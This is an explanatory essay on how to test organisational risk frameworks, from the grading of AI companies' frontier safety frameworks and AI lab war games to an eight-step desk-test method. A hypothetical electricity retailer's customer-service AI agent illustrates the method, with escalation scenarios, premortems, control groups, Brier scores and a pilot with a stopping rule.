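### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, and two colleagues reviewed all the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

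Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The framework scores also don't measure performance in deployment, because the researchers graded only the documents. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good or whether anyone follows it. A company could earn marks for setting a threshold that is far too high, or score too well by making detailed promises that it follows through on poorly. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised.

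Anthropic's top score shows even more clearly that grading a written framework can overstate what a company does. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, which was in force for most of the eleven months when the classifiers weren't checking contractors' traffic. Scores can also understate a company's practice, since it may do more than it writes down. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent in this grading, just below Meta's 21, but another assessment that counted wider evidence gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5.

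The raters work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring. The median excludes six other companies that had promised frameworks but had not published any.

### Rehearsals with and without published results

Axios reported in October 2026 that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were also running war games about emergencies such as a huge cyberattack carried out with their products, or a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) quotes OpenAI as confirming that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment.

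Neither company's findings appear in these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercises exposed any faults or whether anyone fixed them. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that finance ministers from the G7 group of large economies have approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks. These exercises were still at the planning stage in October 2026. There are good reasons not to publish weaknesses that attackers could use, but Exercise Cygnus showed the harm in keeping lessons from the people who need them.

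Anthropic has publicly rehearsed one part of its framework. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version of a report that the framework might later require. It assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's intentions and concluded that the risk was very low. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent review by METR. This was closer to an operations-based exercise than to a tabletop exercise, because staff assessed real models and reviewers critiqued their work.

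The first full risk report followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. The report relied on a small staff survey in which one missing answer was counted as a "no", and METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion without the outside evidence.

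## How to make a desk test harder to pass

A desk test is most useful when a defective framework would probably fail it. Organisers can make such a failure more likely in eight steps, which begin with deciding what would count as failure and end with a small pilot. Experiments support some of the steps, but others rest mainly on the advice of people who run exercises.

The research behind that advice is thin. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies that could help public health agencies design better exercises. Ten describe just one exercise each, and many of the lessons are the organisers' own reflections. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, one of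 them a randomised trial. Ten recorded participants' reactions, and ten measured what they had learned. Only two tracked what participants did afterwards, and one of those is the Manchester bombing study. In the other, some people who had taken a disaster medicine course became preparedness coordinators or began training as simulation instructors, which doesn't show how they would handle a disaster.

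To see how the steps fit together, suppose the electricity retailer replaces its chatbot with an AI agent that can issue refunds, set up payment plans and switch tariffs. The central rule of its new escalation framework is that a call-centre worker who hears of a possible error by the agent must phone the duty manager within 30 minutes of the customer's first contact. The duty manager can then stop the agent from changing accounts. All the retailer's figures are illustrative.

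### 1. Write down what would count as failure

Before anyone sees a scenario, the retailer writes down that the framework fails if staff escalate fewer than 80 per cent of genuine errors on time, escalate more than half of the false alarms, or do no better than colleagues who have never seen the framework. An internal auditor keeps this record and will score the test.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and someone could reasonably argue for 70 or 90. But a retailer that chose the figure after the test would be tempted to pick one its staff had just reached. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that one security team may count an alert as a success when another would expect someone to investigate and contain the attack. It is an opinion piece, with no data on whether agreeing the criteria first helps. OpenAI's replay study supports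 this step better, because registering the first forecasts in advance made their disappointing results hard to hide.

An exercise should also have one main aim, according to Chambers and colleagues, although most of the exercises they reviewed had several. Training and assessment, for example, require the facilitator to behave differently. A facilitator who is training staff should help someone who gets stuck, but one who is assessing the framework should say nothing and record the time.

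Writing the criteria takes an hour or two of argument. If the framework later fails, managers have the harder task of telling their board.

### 2. Take scenarios from outsiders and incident records

People who write a framework tend to overlook the same things in its test scenarios as they did in the framework itself. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) show how much a single group can miss. They ran two workshops on the same day to identify risks in a service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had five participants with the same mix of jobs and used the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group asked "what if" questions and listed 61 risks in two hours. The other used a more detailed method and listed 72 in six hours.

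The first group had found only 32 per cent of the second group's risks, counting partial matches as half. If the first group's 61 risks were also 32 per cent of all the risks that exist, the total would be about 190, and roughly 80 would be on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. If both groups found the obvious risks and missed the obscure ones, the true total is higher.

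Investigations of real incidents at the same service had found that communication with other health services, especially family doctors, was a major problem. This problem was largely missing from both lists, partly because the task diagram stopped at the edge of the service. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the point aside because it didn't fit the method. These results support using incident records more strongly than hiring outsiders, since all ten participants already worked for or with the service.

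The retailer uses both invented and real cases. A debt adviser and a former fraud investigator write six scenarios. A random number generator picks six more from last year's complaint log, and the organisers put the agent in the place of whoever made the original mistake. They may not swap a dull case for a more exciting one. Two of the six logged cases turn out to be false alarms. Few people would bother to invent a false alarm, but without some in the test, staff could pass by escalating everything.

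The outsiders charge for a few days' work, and removing customers' names from the log entries takes an afternoon. The log contains only what somebody recorded, a limit that more money won't remove.

### 3. Start from the failure and work backwards

An ordinary bank stress test calculates the loss from a given shock, while a reverse stress test starts with the loss and looks for a shock that could cause it. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) required each of 110 banks to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its main capital ratio by three percentage points. The ECB says this test focuses on how well a bank can analyse the ways such risks might affect its business, whereas a traditional test concentrates on measuring the effect on capital.

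Fixing the loss in advance prevents a bank from choosing a shock too mild to hurt it, but the bank still chooses the cause and can pick a familiar one. Pielichata (2026) reports in *Crisis?* that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. According to *ECB publishes 2026 Stress Test on Geopolitical Risks results*, a summary by the Austrian regulator FMA, the banks were generally able to produce meaningful scenarios, but the ECB saw room for improvement in some of their stress-testing frameworks.

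The premortem applies the same idea to a plan. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely, and everyone writes down reasons before the group discusses them. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on a book by the psychologist Gary Klein, allows about an hour for the exercise.

In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, participants listed about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. Collins's *The premortem* identifies this experiment as the source of the 30 per cent figure in the claim, often repeated, that this kind of thinking makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

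Later experiments did measure quality. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop compared premortems with brainstorming. As Collins describes the study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to work on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were more likely to find the risks that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

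The evidence closest to real behaviour comes from an experiment in M. Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017). Fifty-two US Army cadets completed six field exercises in teams, half with a premortem and half with the army's usual way of checking a plan. After a premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. In a second experiment, 72 people checked an engineering plan using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario, and the number of problems they found did not differ significantly. A third experiment, with 82 participants, favoured the premortem.

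Several studies measured confidence instead. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, according to Collins. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that confidence fell among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The students never saw either plan carried out, so nobody knows whether they were overconfident.

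In the four studies in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), 2,345 participants predicted their own success at tasks such as forecasting basketball results, meeting a health goal or solving anagrams. The premortem made them less overconfident, but they also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It didn't affect whether they did anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals working on personal goals, so a team reviewing a company's plan may behave differently. Still, the retailer should expect its team to talk more about the vendor changing its model than about the retailer's own weekend staffing. It could ask everyone for at least one cause that the retailer controls, though nobody has tested whether that helps.

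To write their six scenarios, the outsiders start by assuming that the agent has moved 300 customers to a more expensive tariff and that the duty manager heard about it nine days later. They then work out how that could happen.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds the same habit into safety cases, in answer to the Nimrod inquiry and to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Developers write one layer of the argument at a time and have to look for reasons why it might be wrong before they start the next. They can respond to a challenge in five ways:

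- show that it is mistaken;
- change the system or the argument;
- give grounds for trusting a doubtful document or process;
- add requirements for how people operate the system;
- monitor the system in use for evidence that the argument is wrong.

Independent reviewers then look for anything the developers missed, and the search starts again whenever the system or its use changes.

Hawkins's example is an insulin pump. The first draft of the safety case lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that the materials can cause allergic reactions, so the developers add a fourth. Another challenge is that people may not use the pump as the guide describes. Nobody can determine at a desk whether they will, so the developers specify training and audits, and that part of the safety case stays incomplete until the audit reports arrive.

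This example is the only demonstration so far, and Hawkins leaves validation on larger systems to future work. The people who wrote the argument also do the first search for flaws, and they may miss the same things twice. In the example, the hazard missing from the argument was found in the records of other pumps, which again suggests that incident records are worth reading.

### 4. Give the same scenarios to people without the framework

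Giving the same scenarios to a second group that doesn't have the framework shows how much it adds to what sensible staff would improvise anyway.

In a good experiment of this kind, seventeen surgical teams from three hospitals dealt with 106 staged emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding, in a simulated operating theatre. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them, and every team did better with the checklists. This is strong evidence that the checklists work when people use them, but it doesn't show that people will use them on an ordinary day, which seems to have been the problem with the routine surgical checklist in Ontario.

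A surgeon can be tested with a checklist and then without it, but staff can't forget a framework they have just learned, so the retailer needs two separate groups. It randomly divides 24 call-centre workers into two groups of 12. One group gets an hour's training in the framework. The other gets an hour's training in spotting AI errors in general, so that any difference between the groups can't come just from having had some training. One person from each group handles each scenario. The table shows how many minutes each person took to reach the duty manager, and "never" means not within two hours.

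| Scenario | Source | With framework | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund twice | Outsiders | 9 | 22 |
| Agent deletes a note that a customer relies on medical equipment | Outsiders | 6 | 14 |
| Agent sets up a payment plan without consent | Outsiders | 18 | 41 |
| Agent reveals a neighbour's address | Outsiders | 11 | 16 |
| Agent closes the wrong account | Outsiders | 14 | 35 |
| Agent moves 300 customers to a dearer tariff | Outsiders | 27 | Never |
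| Agent gives the wrong closing date for a discount | Log | 24 | 90 |
| Agent refuses a valid refund; customer calls through an interpreter | Log | Never | Never |
| Agent promises an engineer but books none; customer calls on a Saturday | Log | 38 | 33 |
| Agent threatens to disconnect a customer who has paid | Log | 21 | 52 |
| False alarm: customer misreads a correct bill | Log | 12 | Never |
| False alarm: customer reports an error that staff have already fixed | Log | Never | Never |

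Staff using the framework escalated eight of the ten genuine errors within 30 minutes, exactly the 80 per cent the retailer had required. They also escalated one of the two false alarms. The framework passes, but with only ten genuine errors tested, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 50 per cent.

The retailer learns more from the comparison than from the pass. Staff with the framework escalated eight of the ten errors on time and staff without it escalated three, so the retailer can credit the framework with about five of the eight successes. In the nine pairs with different results, the person with the framework was faster eight times. If the framework made no difference, a split that uneven in either direction would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

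Both failures were in scenarios from the log. That could be chance, since two failures distributed at random among the ten scenarios would both fall in the four from the log 13 per cent of the time. It could also mean that real complaints are messier than invented ones, even those invented by outsiders.

The second group doubles the staff time, to about 48 hours if each person spends two hours on training and testing. An organisation with six employees is too small for that, but it could at least ask two of them to work through the scenarios before they read the framework.

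### 5. Replace talk with action

The times in the table would mean little if staff had only said what they would do, so the retailer gets trained callers to ring its call centre during normal shifts and complain about test accounts in the live system. Staff know that test calls will come that month, but not when. They have to find the duty manager's number themselves and use the real complaint log.

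The Saturday scenario took 38 minutes because the weekend contact list still named a manager who had left in March. In the interpreter scenario, the call went through an outside interpreting service whose staff couldn't open the log, so the complaint got no further. A discussion in a meeting room would probably have missed both faults, because everyone would have assumed the list was correct and the log was accessible.

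Banks have a much more demanding version called threat-led testing, which includes the Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the TIBER-EU framework used by central banks in the European Union. Specialists study who might attack a particular bank and how. Hired hackers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, often for weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff have to notice the attack themselves. Neither scheme gives a simple pass or fail, but afterwards the attackers and defenders review the events together and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

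Threat-led testing comes closer to real conditions than any other test in these steps, but outsiders have little evidence about whether it reduces harm. Individual results are confidential because publishing them would help criminals, so researchers can't easily check whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks.

For ordinary exercises, the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed recommend using the real names of people and organisations, a realistic timescale and some ambiguity in the early information. They also recommend asking specific questions with a time limit, such as whether to close the schools now. One study found that participants may be less comfortable making mistakes depending on who else is present, so a junior employee may say little in front of the chief executive. This advice is sensible, but it comes from experience rather than from experiments that compared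 realistic exercises with less realistic ones.

Realistic tests take time and money. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, write that disaster simulation exercises take enormous amounts of both. Unannounced tests can also upset staff and keep real customers waiting. The retailer lets two managers cancel the test calls at any moment, and they do so during a storm. They are right to cancel, but as a result the test never covers the night when the framework would be under most strain.

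A quick version is still useful. Anyone can call the weekend number on a Sunday or ask a colleague to open the log, and either takes about five minutes.

### 6. Record predictions and score them later

A desk test usually ends with a statement such as "the framework is ready for use", which almost nothing could prove wrong. The retailer instead asks the team responsible for the framework to predict what will happen in a pilot and to give each prediction a probability. The auditor keeps the predictions.

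| Prediction about the pilot | Probability |
|---|---|
| Staff escalate at least 70 per cent of genuine errors within 30 minutes | 90% |
| No more than half of all escalations are false alarms | 70% |
| Duty managers decide on at least 90 per cent of escalations within 15 minutes | 60% |
| At least one error is of a kind that none of the 12 scenarios covered | 80% |
| No customer loses power because of the agent | 95% |

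The Brier score measures how close such probabilities come to what happens. For N predictions, it is

BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where f is the probability the team gave and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Being confidently wrong is expensive, since a prediction of 90 per cent adds only 0.01 to the sum if it comes true but 0.81 if it doesn't.

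Five predictions are too few to judge a forecaster. The score becomes useful after several tests, when the retailer can see whether events the team calls 90 per cent likely happen about nine times in ten. If they happen only six times in ten, the board can give less weight to the team's next assurance.

The team may not get better at predicting. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had public ratings of their strength and, on average, almost 19 years' experience. On average, they believed they were 89 points better than their ratings. A player who was that much better would expect to win about 63 per cent of the points, rather than half, against an opponent with the same rating. If chess players stay overconfident after so much feedback, a yearly score may not make a compliance team less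 overconfident. But it does give other people a record to check, and it takes about an hour per test.

### 7. Give each fault an owner, a deadline and a retest

The retailer puts a name and a date beside every fault to avoid the mistake of Greater Manchester Police, which left a known fault unrepaired after Exercise Winchester Accord.

| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weekend contact list named a manager who had left | Head of the duty managers | Three days | An unannounced call on each of the next two Sundays |
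| Interpreters could not open the complaint log | IT manager | Four weeks | Two new test calls through interpreters |
| A worker escalated a correct bill as an error | Training manager | Two weeks | Three new bills, one of them wrong |

The last column matters because people can complete a repair that doesn't work. FedScoop points out that closing a repair ticket shows that somebody completed an action, not that the defence improved. The IT manager might give the interpreters access to the log without realising that its forms are too complicated to fill in during a call.

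Chambers and colleagues describe two kinds of debrief that help produce such a list. A "hot" debrief straight after the exercise records immediate reactions, and a "cold" one a few weeks later gives people time to think. They also advise including people with the power to make the changes. Otherwise, the retailer might give the interpreter problem to a call-centre supervisor who can't change the log.

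Neither exercise review includes an experiment that isolates the effect of assigning owners and deadlines. The best evidence for assigning them is the contrast between the American bank stress test of 2009 and Exercise Alice. Keeping the list costs little, but the repairs may be expensive. The retailer may find that it needs a second duty manager at weekends, and somebody would have to approve the expense.

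### 8. Run a small pilot with a stopping rule

After the repairs and retests, the retailer lets the agent serve 2,000 customers for a planned eight weeks. A reviewer from outside the team reads every complaint these customers make, through any channel, so that errors nobody escalated are counted too.

The retailer also decides in advance when to stop. It will suspend the agent at once if an error leaves anyone without power. It expects about 50 genuine errors in eight weeks, so it will also stop after the sixteenth late escalation. At that point, staff could escalate at most 34 of the 50 on time, or 68 per cent, which is below the predicted 70. Some of Amsterdam's Smart Check team wanted more time after their pilot went badly, and a written rule makes such an extension harder to justify.

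The sixteenth late escalation comes in week five:

| How the complaint arrived | Genuine errors | Escalated within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By phone | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| By email or web form | 16 | 2 (13%) |
| Total | 27 | 11 (41%) |

For phone calls, the result is almost the same as in the desk test, but all 12 scenarios in that test were phone calls. The outsiders hadn't specified how the complaints would arrive, and the organisers chose the method that was easiest to stage. The random draw didn't help, because emails go to the billing department, which keeps its own records. Billing staff had never heard of the framework and usually read their messages the next morning.

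The other four predictions come true. The five squared errors are 0.81, 0.09, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.0025, and their average, 0.22, is the team's Brier score. That is only slightly better than answering 50 per cent to everything, and nearly three-quarters of the score comes from the one confident mistake. If the team had given that prediction a probability of 60 per cent, its score would have been 0.13.

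The retailer can now repair the fault by training the billing staff, having someone check the inbox every 20 minutes, and testing the new arrangement with emailed complaints before it restarts the pilot. This takes five weeks and annoys some customers, but a full launch would have exposed every customer to the same delay, and without the reviewer the retailer might not have noticed it.

### What remains out of reach of a desk test

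Nobody has tested these eight steps together. Using the second group of staff has the strongest support, because a randomised comparison can isolate the framework's effect within the exercise, and the operating-theatre study shows that such a comparison is practical. Several experiments have tested premortems, with mixed results. The case for outside scenario writers, criteria fixed in advance, and owners and deadlines rests mostly on reasoning and individual failures.

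Even if the retailer had followed every step perfectly, its desk test couldn't have shown that 59 per cent of errors would reach it in writing, because learning that requires counting real complaints. A desk test also can't show how staff will behave in a year, when half of those who took the training may have left.

The hardest thing to learn is whether the framework makes customers better off. The pilot measured how quickly staff escalated errors, but not how much money customers lost. To test whether the framework reduces those losses, the retailer could introduce it at its call centres one at a time, in random order, and compare customers' losses at centres that have it with losses at centres still waiting for it. This trial would need several centres, a reliable record of losses and probably a year or more.
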